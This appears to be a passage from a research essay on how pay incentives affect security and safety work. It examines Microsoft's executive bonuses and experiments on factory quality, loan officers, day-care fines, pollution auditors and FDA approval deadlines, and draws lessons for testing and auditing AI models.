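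The bonus formula did not reflect the problem, and put Nadella's operational performance at 151.67% of target for the year in which both attacks came to light. The board cut his bonus afterwards, but only because he raised the issue himself. Nadella may now expect a similar cut after another bad year, which would be a real incentive, but an executive less willing to volunteer for a cut has less reason to fear one.

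### Security's share of the chief executive's pay

For fiscal 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025, the board made security a separate bonus category. The table breaks down Nadella's target pay of $60 million, using the weights in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). Target pay is what an executive receives for exactly meeting every goal.

| Part of Nadella's pay | Target value | Share of target pay |
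|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4.2% |
| Cash bonus for revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 8.75% |
| Cash bonus for security | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Cash bonus for products, customers and other stakeholders | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Cash bonus for culture | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Shares for revenue growth at Azure, the cloud business | $17.5 million | 29.2% |
| Shares for growth in other commercial cloud revenue | $17.5 million | 29.2% |
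| Shares for growth in consumer services revenue | $7.5 million | 12.5% |
| Shares for growth in Xbox content and services revenue | $7.5 million | 12.5% |

Security made up 10% of the cash bonus but only 1.25% of target pay, because 83% of the package was in shares and all four measures that determined the number of shares were about revenue growth. Xbox revenue counted for ten times as much as security.

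Nadella scored 140% out of a possible 200% for security, which earned him $1.05 million. Azure's revenue grew by 34.58% on the measure that Microsoft uses for pay, a little short of the target. At that level, one more percentage point of growth would have added about $1.16 million to the target value of Nadella's shares. If work on security had slowed Azure's growth by one point, he would have lost more than if he had scored zero for security. If his security score had fallen from 140% to 100%, he would have lost $300,000, about as much as from losing a quarter of a point of Azure growth.

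These figures leave out a final adjustment for how Microsoft's shares perform against those of other large companies, which can raise the number of shares awarded by half or cut it by a quarter. The award that finished in June 2025 received the maximum increase. On a $50 million award, that added almost $27 million at the original share price, whereas the highest and lowest possible security payouts differ by $1.5 million.

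The shares also give Nadella a reason to prevent breaches. Microsoft requires its chief executive to hold shares worth 15 times salary, or $37.5 million. A breach that lowered the share price by 3% would cost a chief executive with that minimum about $1.1 million, slightly more than the whole security bonus. So 1.25% understates Nadella's financial interest in avoiding a breach that investors notice. It is a better measure of how much the board added by creating the security category, and that amount is far less than the $5.46 million Nadella gave up the year before.

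Microsoft also has a clawback policy, but it covers accounting restatements and serious legal or compliance violations. It applies to a violation only if the executive committed it, knew about it or deliberately ignored it. An executive who neglected security without breaking the law would probably keep the money.

### Checking the score

Readers can check the Azure payout themselves. The board set a threshold of 29.23% growth and a target of 36.76%. Actual growth was 71% of the way from the threshold to the target, and the payout was 85.52%. These figures fit a rule that pays half the award at the threshold, all of it at the target, and proportionate amounts in between. The company's revenue goal follows the same pattern.

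Nobody can do this for the security score of 140%, which Microsoft supports with five achievements. The company devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, made "quantifiable progress" on all six parts of the plan, started a cybersecurity programme with European governments, worked with government leaders on new threats, and helped non-profits, including more than 700 rural hospitals. Only the progress on the plan bears directly on whether Microsoft's own systems became safer, and the company doesn't quantify it there. The number of engineers measures effort, and helping hospitals, though worthwhile, doesn't make Azure more secure. An AI company that scored safety this way could reward its leaders for publishing research and briefing ministers in a year when it rushed its red teaming.

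A board has good reasons to use judgement. If pay depended strictly on the share of accounts with a secure login, managers might delete accounts that were hard to secure or neglect dangers that this measure didn't cover. Directors from outside management made the final decision about Nadella, which gave the process some independence, but they considered input from Microsoft's senior executives and Nadella's own evaluation of the year. A board could keep its discretion and still publish the plan's results and explain how they influenced the score.

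Security was the lowest of Nadella's three operational scores, behind products and customers at 160% and culture at 155%, so the directors did make some distinction. But the average was 151.67%, the same as the year before, when there was no security category. This may well be a coincidence, because the scores appear to be round numbers.

Microsoft discloses less about the other leaders covered by Bell's promise. Operational performance determines half of the cash bonus for the other four executives in the proxy, but Microsoft publishes only a combined score for each. If the three categories counted equally, security determined about 1.8% of the target pay of Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Bell, the head of the security business, was not among the five executives, so the proxy doesn't show how much pay he stood to lose if the plan failed.

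### The 2026 filing

Microsoft filed its next proxy statement in October 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's total pay fell by about 6%, from $96.4 million to $90.6 million, and that weak Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which draws on the Seattle Times, puts that bonus at $10.3 million. This is more than the previous year's $9.56 million, so if Xbox did reduce the bonus, other results must have more than offset the reduction.

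Neither article gives the new security score, and nobody can work it out from the total. If the target and weights stayed the same, moving the score from zero to the maximum would change the bonus by only $1.5 million, and strong financial results could hide a very poor score. Tying pay to security can have a reputational effect only if someone notices when the score is low, but the press attributed the change in pay to the sales of a games business.

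Microsoft's shareholders vote on executive pay at its annual meeting, which the company's *Annual Meeting* page lists for 8 December 2026. Microsoft described this vote as advisory in the previous year's proxy. More than 91% of votes in 2024 supported the executives' pay, so investors have put little pressure on the board to give security more weight.

### Whether security improved

Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* calls security and quality "non-negotiable" and reports significant progress on the Secure Future Initiative. The management reporting this progress also runs the plan and receives the bonus.

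Microsoft made some of its clearest progress before the bonus category existed. By May 2024, as Bell reported when announcing the link to pay, the company had removed 730,000 outdated or substandard applications from its systems and made a second login check the default across more than a million of the separate customer-style environments it uses internally. This suggests that embarrassing breaches, and the official investigation that followed one of them, can get a company to act without any change to its bonus plan. Executives might have expected a link to pay by then, but Microsoft had not published a formula.

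In July 2025, hackers broke into organisations that run Microsoft's SharePoint software on their own servers, using flaws that the company's first patches had not fully fixed. The attack came three weeks or less after the end of the fiscal year for which Nadella scored 140%, and Microsoft does not mention it among the reasons for the score. An annual bonus can leave out consequences that appear after the year ends. But the attack isn't good evidence that the bonus failed, because SharePoint contains a lot of old code and the flaws may have been there long before anyone's pay depended on security.

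One or two years of data on breaches could not settle the question anyway, for the same reason that a few launches without an accident are weak evidence of care. If a company averaged one serious breach a year and a new policy halved that rate, the chance of a year without one would rise only from about 37% to 61%. The time engineers take to fix serious flaws would be a better measure, since there are many more flaws than major breaches.

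The bigger obstacle to judging the effect of the pay link is that Microsoft changed many things at once. Along with the link, Bell announced new deputy security chiefs, weekly reviews by senior leaders, quarterly reviews by the board and the use of security as a factor in hiring. The company also assigned a very large number of engineers to security. If its systems are safer now, any of these changes could be responsible, as could pressure from government customers. Because breaches prompted the reform, Microsoft started from an unusually bad period and might have improved somewhat anyway.

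Microsoft could have learned more by introducing the security bonus in a few divisions first and comparing how quickly those divisions and the others fixed flaws. The comparison would have been imperfect because engineers move between divisions and share code. An outside review would also help, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, the obvious choice to conduct one, in January 2025.

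Even a clear success at Microsoft would be only limited evidence that similar bonuses would work for testing AI models. Microsoft's security teams have long lists of known weaknesses, use standard repairs, and hear from customers after a breach. Red teamers often don't know which dangerous abilities to look for, and have no agreed standard for when they have looked hard enough. A bonus can therefore be tied to completed security repairs, but would be difficult to tie to model testing in the same way. The two kinds of work overlap most in protecting a model's weights from theft, where a bonus like Microsoft's could be used with few changes.

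### Pay for AI growth

In the same 2024 letter that announced the security category, Microsoft's compensation committee wrote that it had also tied executive pay more closely to the company's leadership in AI. The AI change is much larger. The Azure measure, which determines 29% of Nadella's target pay, includes revenue from customers' use of AI services. AI adoption also counts toward the cash bonus. The 2025 proxy lists more than 100 million monthly users of Microsoft's Copilot assistants and the launch of a service that lets companies build AI applications among the reasons for Nadella's 160% score for products and customers.

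AI safety plays a much smaller part in Microsoft's executive pay. The performance indicators that the company lists for its executives include innovation, market share, quality, compliance and sustainability, but not the testing of AI models. Microsoft does cite Nadella's promotion of "responsible AI innovation" in policy work, as part of one of the six achievements behind his culture score. If that achievement accounted for a full sixth of the score, it would have determined about 0.2% of his target pay, or $125,000. In the proxy, Microsoft also credits its president, Brad Smith, with sponsoring efforts to strengthen responsible AI practices, but it gives no separate score for this.

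Launches are also easier to see than tests in the proxy's business review. Microsoft reports that its AI platform offered 15 new OpenAI models on the day they came out. OpenAI tests its models before release, and Microsoft may have tested them as well, but shareholders can't tell from this passage whether any of the launches should have been delayed.

Microsoft ties an unusually large amount of pay to AI. Haggerty found few AI goals in executive pay plans, but most of those also reward adoption and skills, mainly at companies that use AI rather than develop it. These plans still matter to developers, because a customer whose executives earn a bonus for adopting AI quickly has less reason to ask how thoroughly the supplier tested it.

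### Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta

Anthropic published details of its executive pay for the first time in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public. According to press reports, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received about $18 million, and the executives' 2026 awards depend on their staying at the company and on the public offering. Neither condition requires a model to pass a safety test.

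Making executives' awards conditional on a public offering can encourage or discourage caution. Executives who need the offering to go ahead have a reason to show investors a strong new model beforehand, but also to avoid a scandal, because a serious incident in the weeks before the sale could postpone it. Both effects end once the company has listed. After that, executives benefit from staying and from a higher share price, as they would with ordinary equity.

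Even without a safety condition in their awards, Anthropic's leaders have reason to be careful. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, which can dismiss an executive who ignores the company's safety policy. Still, a company that has made safety central to its reputation apparently did not think it necessary, or perhaps workable, to include a safety measure in these awards. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to explain its executive pay regularly, so outsiders will be able to see if that changes.

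Part of the large share award that Sundar Pichai received in 2022 from Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, depended on how well Alphabet's shares performed against those of other large companies. Safety affects that part of the award only to the extent that investors value it when they price Alphabet's shares.

A safety bonus may not influence the person with the most power over a launch. Meta's proxy statements have for years listed a $1 salary and no bonus or share award for Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company through shares with extra votes. A safety measure in Meta's bonus plan could influence the executives who advise him on a launch, but he could overrule them without losing any bonus. His only reasons to wait would be the law, his convictions or the effect on his existing fortune.

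### Pay below the top

Most of the people who plan tests, fix faults and argue about launch dates never appear in a filing. Microsoft's proxy statement covers five executives in detail and doesn't show how the security priority affects anyone else's rating or bonus. Outsiders can't tell whether a manager treats it as a serious part of the review or as a box in which every employee writes a sentence about completing security training.

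Public information about ordinary employees' pay tends to come from leaked memos. In November 2026, Microsoft changed how it pays employees at Azure. Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model* describes a memo, first reported by Bloomberg, in which Azure's head, Arun Ulagaratchagan, promised additional share awards to employees with the highest ratings. Those who fall short must attend formal discussions with their managers. The memo calls for "a meaningful step-change in impact" and cites intense competition in AI. Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* quotes Microsoft as saying it wants to reward its strongest performers and give everyone clear expectations. Neither article mentions security or safety.

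Whether this helps or harms security depends on how managers decide the ratings. In an invented example, the top rating brings an extra $40,000 in shares. Finishing a new feature raises an engineer's chance of getting that rating by 15 percentage points, and repairing an old security flaw raises it by five. The engineer gains $4,000 more, on average, by choosing the feature. If Microsoft doubles the award, the difference rises to $8,000. But if managers take the 2024 security priority seriously enough to give more credit for the repair than for the feature, the larger award will strengthen the incentive to do the repair. The public doesn't know which kind of work the reviews favour.

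At about the same time, Microsoft offered buyouts to around 60,000 employees. Rediff, citing Reuters, reports that security staff were exempt. Marketing and commercial staff were exempt too, so this is only weak evidence that the company is protecting its security work from cuts. Microsoft may just not have wanted to lose people in any of these areas.

Private companies disclose even less. OpenAI doesn't publish a proxy statement, so outsiders can't look up what determines the bonuses of the chief executive, who makes its go/no-go decisions, or of the leaders on its Safety Advisory Group. A private company could tie bonuses to safety much more strongly than Microsoft does, or reward only launches, without having to disclose it.

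Microsoft's proxy reports on an annual risk assessment that covers pay for both executives and employees below executive level. Microsoft concluded that its pay policies do not create risks "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on Microsoft". Because the company earned $101.8 billion in profit that year, its pay policies could contribute to serious harm to other people without having a material effect on Microsoft itself.

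## Experiments on pay, quality and honest inspection

Because Microsoft changed so much at once, nobody can isolate the effect of its security bonus. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning pay schemes by lottery. If two groups start out alike and only one gets a bonus, the bonus is the most likely cause of any later difference between them. Economists have done this, or something close to it, with factory workers, bank staff, parents and pollution auditors. None of these people built or tested AI models, so the results apply to AI companies only as far as the situations are similar.

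### Faster work and hidden defects

The multitask model predicts that a bonus for quantity will draw effort away from quality if managers can't see quality. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction on 126 workers doing simple jobs, such as packing clocks and alarms, at five factories in Fujian, China. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced each defect to a worker.

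After a baseline period of several hours, half the workers received a letter offering extra pay for each unit above an hourly target. The target averaged 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus, which added about 40% to basic pay, raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the encouraging letter.

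Whether the bonus is worthwhile depends on how much a defect costs. As an invented example, suppose a worker normally makes 100 clocks, two of them faulty, and with the bonus makes 116, four of them faulty. The factory gains 14 good clocks and has two more to repair, which is probably a worthwhile trade. An AI company that launched 16% more models and missed 72% more serious faults could end up far worse off, because a single fault in a model can cost more than several launches earn.

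Workers on a fixed hourly wage reacted much more strongly than those on piece rates. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%, while piece-rate workers produced only 3.7% more and their defects did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Piece-rate workers were probably already working close to their limit, and their quality may have suffered before the experiment began. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the factories had chosen the basic pay schemes themselves. Salaried AI engineers look more like the hourly workers, but launches already help them win promotion and raise the value of their shares. A launch bonus might therefore affect them less than the experiment affected the hourly workers, because their existing incentives have already caused some of the harm.

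Quality doesn't always fall. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no trade-off on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor with people whose work is much more like a safety tester's. An economics journal paid its referees, the experts who judge submitted papers, to send their reports before a deadline, and the reports arrived sooner. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their anonymous comments to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

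An AI company that pays for speed could therefore limit the harm by recording who ran each test and having a colleague repeat some of them. This would expose skipped or rushed tests, but not dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for.

### Loan officers as gatekeepers

Approving a loan is similar to deciding whether a model is ready, because someone has to judge imperfect evidence, reading it properly takes effort, and a bad decision may do no visible harm for months. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, to assess real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session had six files, four from borrowers who repaid, one from a borrower who defaulted and one from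 an applicant whom the lender had rejected. The officers didn't know these proportions.

The researchers assigned pay schemes at random. Under the basic scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that went bad, and 10 rupees for declining. An officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. A volume scheme paid for every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid, so such an officer would approve everything. A strict scheme paid more for approving good loans and deducted money for approving bad ones.

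The volume scheme raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points, from 71%, and lowered profit per loan by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan. Under the strict scheme, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, yet they approved almost as many loans overall, and profit per loan rose by $149 to $176. They also read more carefully under the strict scheme. In some sessions, officers could view two sections of each file for free, and each additional section cost them 3 rupees. They viewed about four sections on average, including the free ones, and the strict scheme raised this by 0.8 to 1.2.

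The volume scheme seems to have affected judgement more than effort. Officers on it didn't read significantly less than those on the basic scheme, but they gave applicants better risk ratings, even though the ratings didn't affect their pay and the experiment's staff never reviewed them. The paper reports this inflation as up to 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) in one place and 0.16 in another. The officers may have missed warning signs, wanted to justify their approvals, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. A bank that looked only at the ratings could conclude that its riskier loans were the safer ones. An AI company's board could be misled in the same way if the people who rate a model's risks gain from its launch, which strengthens the case for paying them in cash instead of shares.

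Cole and colleagues also tested deferral by paying some officers 90 days later. Under the strict scheme, officers paid immediately bought about 1.2 more sections per file than those on the basic scheme. When the same sums came 90 days later, officers bought about half a section fewer than the basic group, so the delay eliminated the gain in effort. Deferral also seemed to make the volume scheme less harmful, though the evidence is weaker. An AI company could use both effects by paying promptly for careful testing and deferring rewards for launches.

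However, the experiment left out the main benefit of deferring pay, which is that a company can see how a decision turned out before it pays. The researchers already knew which loans had gone bad, so they learned nothing by waiting. For a real bank or AI company, learning the outcome first may be worth some loss of effort.

Another group received 200 rupees at the start of each session and could lose it by approving bad loans, much as a manager can lose a deferred bonus through malus. These officers read somewhat more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and their loans were only slightly more profitable. Losing 200 rupees is very minor compared with losing a job or a large share award, so the result is weak evidence against clawback.

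Even on the volume scheme, officers turned down some applications they would have earned money by approving. They also differed greatly in thoroughness, with an officer at the 75th percentile for effort reading about 45% more sections than one at the 25th. Personality helped explain how much officers read, but it had little influence on how they responded to money. This suggests that hiring careful people and paying them well for good judgement would each help, and that neither can replace the other.

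The volume scheme's harm probably carries over to AI companies more easily than the strict scheme's benefits. A company can reward launches just by counting them, but it can't reward good judgement unless it eventually learns which decisions were right. One or two of every six files the loan officers reviewed were bad, and the researchers could identify them. Serious harm from an AI model is far rarer, and nobody finds out whether a model the company held back would have been safe. The officers also received all their evidence in a file, whereas AI testers have to produce most of theirs.

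### When a penalty becomes a price

An experiment in Israel suggests that a small financial penalty can lead people to do more of what it penalizes. Economists call it crowding out when a payment or penalty weakens a motive that people already had, such as a sense of duty or pride in their work. The strict scheme is based on the opposite assumption, that people do less of something when it costs them money.

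Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. Six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine in week five, charging parents 10 shekels (then about $2.70) if they were more than ten minutes late. These centres each averaged about eight late pick-ups a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after they abolished it. The four centres without a fine had no such increase.

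Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and couldn't decide between them. The first is that the fine gave parents information. A parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel the child, but the fine suggested that nothing worse than a small charge would happen. The second is that the fine changed what being late meant. Parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but the fine made lateness seem like extra childcare they could buy. Either explanation could account for why parents kept arriving late after the fine ended, although the second also assumes that people go on treating something as a purchase even after the price is removed.

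A weighted safety metric could do the same at an AI company. Suppose a manager has always treated fixing a serious fault as a duty, and a new bonus plan deducts $5,000 for each fault left open at launch. The manager may now see launching with the fault as something the company allows for $5,000. If the information explanation is right, the company can solve this by making clear that managers will also lose their jobs for repeated or serious breaches. If the cause is instead the change of meaning, that may not be enough, and a release gate would be safer because it rules out launching with the fault.

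Small rewards can backfire too. In another experiment, the same researchers gave people 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who earned 0.10 shekels, about three cents, for each correct answer did worse than those who weren't offered payment for correct answers. A token prize for finding a fault might likewise make red teamers feel that the company doesn't value their work.

It is unclear how common crowding out is. In online surveys about an imagined day-care centre, people said they would be late less often if there were a fine. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), people accepted money for doing a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, they then paid the partner a low fine, a fine in proportion to the extra work, or nothing. On average, the three groups did equally well, because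 the fines made selfish people more reliable but made people who cared about others less reliable.

It also mattered who received the fine. When the money went to the experimenter instead of the partner, people who cared about others became more reliable, presumably because they could no longer see the fine as compensating the partner. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI company shouldn't give a manager's lost bonus to the testers whose warning the manager ignored, even if that seems fair. The result also suggests that penalties are riskier to use on staff who joined to make AI safe than on those who mainly want the money. A company that applies one bonus plan to both groups could see no change on average and miss the harm to its most conscientious testers.

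### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Most of these experiments changed what people earned for their own work. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the relationship between inspectors and the companies they inspect, and measured the effects on the harm that inspection was supposed to prevent. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants choose and pay their own auditors, who visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

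The rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements, and even the regulator thought the reports were useless.

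Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new system over two years. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, and put about half of them under the new rules at random:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
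- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check plants that were under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The table compares the auditors' readings with these checks. The first row covers all pollutants and is calculated from the study's estimates, and the second covers only airborne particles.

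| Share of readings | Old rules: auditor | Old rules: check | New rules: auditor | New rules: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new rules reduced this by about 80%. As the second row shows, auditors who cheated under the old rules tended to report a figure slightly under the limit, which would attract less attention than a spotless result. Some still did this under the new rules, but far fewer.

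In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of auditors becoming more honest. This is encouraging for AI auditing because it means better incentives can improve the work of existing auditors. It is also a reason not to rely on an auditor's good reputation when the audited company controls the fee.

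### From honest reports to less pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution wasn't statistically significant. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

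The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, but those just over the limit didn't do so much, probably because an honest report was much less likely to lead to a serious penalty for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70% of the time when it was more than ten times the limit.

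An honest audit of an AI model would probably work the same way. If the only consequence of a bad result is embarrassment in a published report, the company may improve the model only when the result is bad enough to alarm customers or prosecutors. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory, but testers in the voluntary American arrangements have no comparable power, so more accurate findings might have little effect on releases.

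### What an AI version would need

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the reforms together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money whatever they report. If someone checks it but plants still choose the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that an accuracy bonus for auditors would work at an AI company that changed nothing else.

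The accuracy bonus is the only part with some separate evidence. When it started, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old rules. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The bonus formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the checks, so an auditor could in principle understate one pollutant, overstate another and still look accurate.

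Someone other than the AI companies would have to choose the auditors and hold the money. A government could collect a fee from every large developer and assign auditors from an approved list. Today, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own embedded assessors, and even METR, which takes no payment, needs the companies to give it access. Random assignment would also be harder because there are only a few qualified organisations, and each may need months to learn how a developer works. For complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

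Some AI tests would be easy to recheck. If a company keeps the exact version of a model, another team can rerun an automated test and compare the scores. Checking even a fifth of results strongly deters anyone who cheats often, because an auditor who invents ten results has an 89% chance that at least one will be rechecked, if the checks are independent. Expert red teaming is harder to verify, because one honest team may find a way round the safeguards that another never thought of. If auditors lose money whenever a second team disagrees with them, they may stick to standard methods and avoid the unusual attacks that are most worth trying.

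One way to check whether inspectors are really looking is to plant faults. Duflo and her coauthors mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI company, or preferably a regulator, could train a test copy of a model to give dangerous help in ten specific situations, then pay red teamers partly for how many they find. If a team found seven, it would be hard to claim that it had barely looked, but with only ten faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the people who plant them can only use dangers they have already thought of.

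## Evidence from drugs, oil, banking and aviation

Drug regulators also have to choose between approving a product now and examining it for longer, and in the United States they have made that choice under deadlines since 1992. That year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug makers fees, and in return the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications on time. The deadline for standard drugs fell from 12 months to ten in 1997. Priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve significantly on existing treatments, get six months.

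The agency's budget depends on meeting these deadlines. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* put the fees at about half of the $680 million the FDA would spend on new drug reviews in 2008. Once a deadline passes, the agency has less reason to hurry, because a late decision does not count towards the target.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

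Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that about 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label. CTV News listed the painkiller Vioxx among the drugs approved just before a deadline. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

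The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Carpenter rechecked the data, admitted leaving out four or five warnings, and said the FDA's own records had missed many more. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors can change these rates substantially. If four of the 13 were mistakes, the first group's rate would fall from 15% to 10%.

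The FDA also disputed the idea behind the study. Janet Woodcock, then its head of drugs, told reporters that it "won't approve a drug if we are not ready". In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, another official argued that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, which would leave only a few unusual drugs for comparison. But only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data were approved in the period before the deadline, so the two sides were evidently counting differently.

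*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines separately whether deadlines change the timing of drug approvals and whether they make approvals worse. It provides strong evidence that deadlines change the timing. The study covered 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it hadn't yet done so. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and by month eight it was almost twelve times less likely than in month six. Approvals did not bunch in month six before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the bunching moved with it.

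The safety analysis covered 337 drugs and adjusted for each drug's novelty, the disease it treated, its priority status and the maker's experience. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Both estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply plausible ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

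The main threat to this result is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers approve the simple ones early, the drugs left for the final weeks will be riskier, however carefully the reviewers work. Carpenter and his coauthors partly addressed this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the result held. They also suggested that rushed labeling could explain the result. Reviewers settle the wording of a drug's label at the end of the process, and in a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time for this. A good drug with a rushed label can harm people who should have had a lower dose or a different medicine.

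FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 paper in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that it contained several clear errors and omitted obvious confounding factors, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected for these problems. A larger team of FDA officials then studied more than 200 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new black box warnings. Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials* that the team could not predict either outcome from how close to the deadline the agency had approved a drug. With only 11 withdrawals, though, they could easily have missed a real effect.

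Two months later, Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported the opposite in the medical journal *JAMA* (katheride reproduces their abstract in *Hot Topics*, a library's research blog). They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and counted safety alerts as well as warnings and withdrawals. Products approved near a deadline had 1.90 times as many of these events as others, with a plausible range of 1.19 to 3.05. Products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest. Hurrying at the end of a long review therefore seems more dangerous than a fast review, perhaps because the quickest approvals go to the drugs with the clearest evidence.

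The 1992 law did not necessarily make medicines less safe overall. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. The fees also paid for many more reviewers, who may have improved the reviews that weren't close to a deadline. Last-minute approvals are probably linked to later harm, but the effect is small or rare enough that competent researchers can still disagree about it, even with data on 300 drugs.

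### A December rush without a target

Regulators also hurry when nobody has set them a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of American approvals, about twice the average of the other months, and for 21% of approvals elsewhere. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

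No agency in the study had an official target for approvals by the end of December, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials want to finish pending reviews before a break. Officials tend to do this by approving, because an approval is a visible achievement, while nobody can see the harm that a rejection or a longer review has prevented.

Drugs approved in December went on to have about 20% more reports of adverse effects than others approved for the same disease in the same year. The European estimate is more precise, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 32%, compared with about zero to 50% for the American one. December approvals also had more reports per drug in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month, as one would expect if a heavier workload led to hastier reviews.

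The paper addresses several rival explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that agencies save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Popular drugs produce more reports of adverse effects because more people take them, but the American result remained after adjusting for market size. Drug makers might also time weak applications to reach a tired reviewer in December. To check this, the researchers worked out when the FDA would have approved each drug if it had taken exactly the allotted time. Drugs due in December on that schedule had no more adverse effects than others, while drugs actually approved in December did have more.

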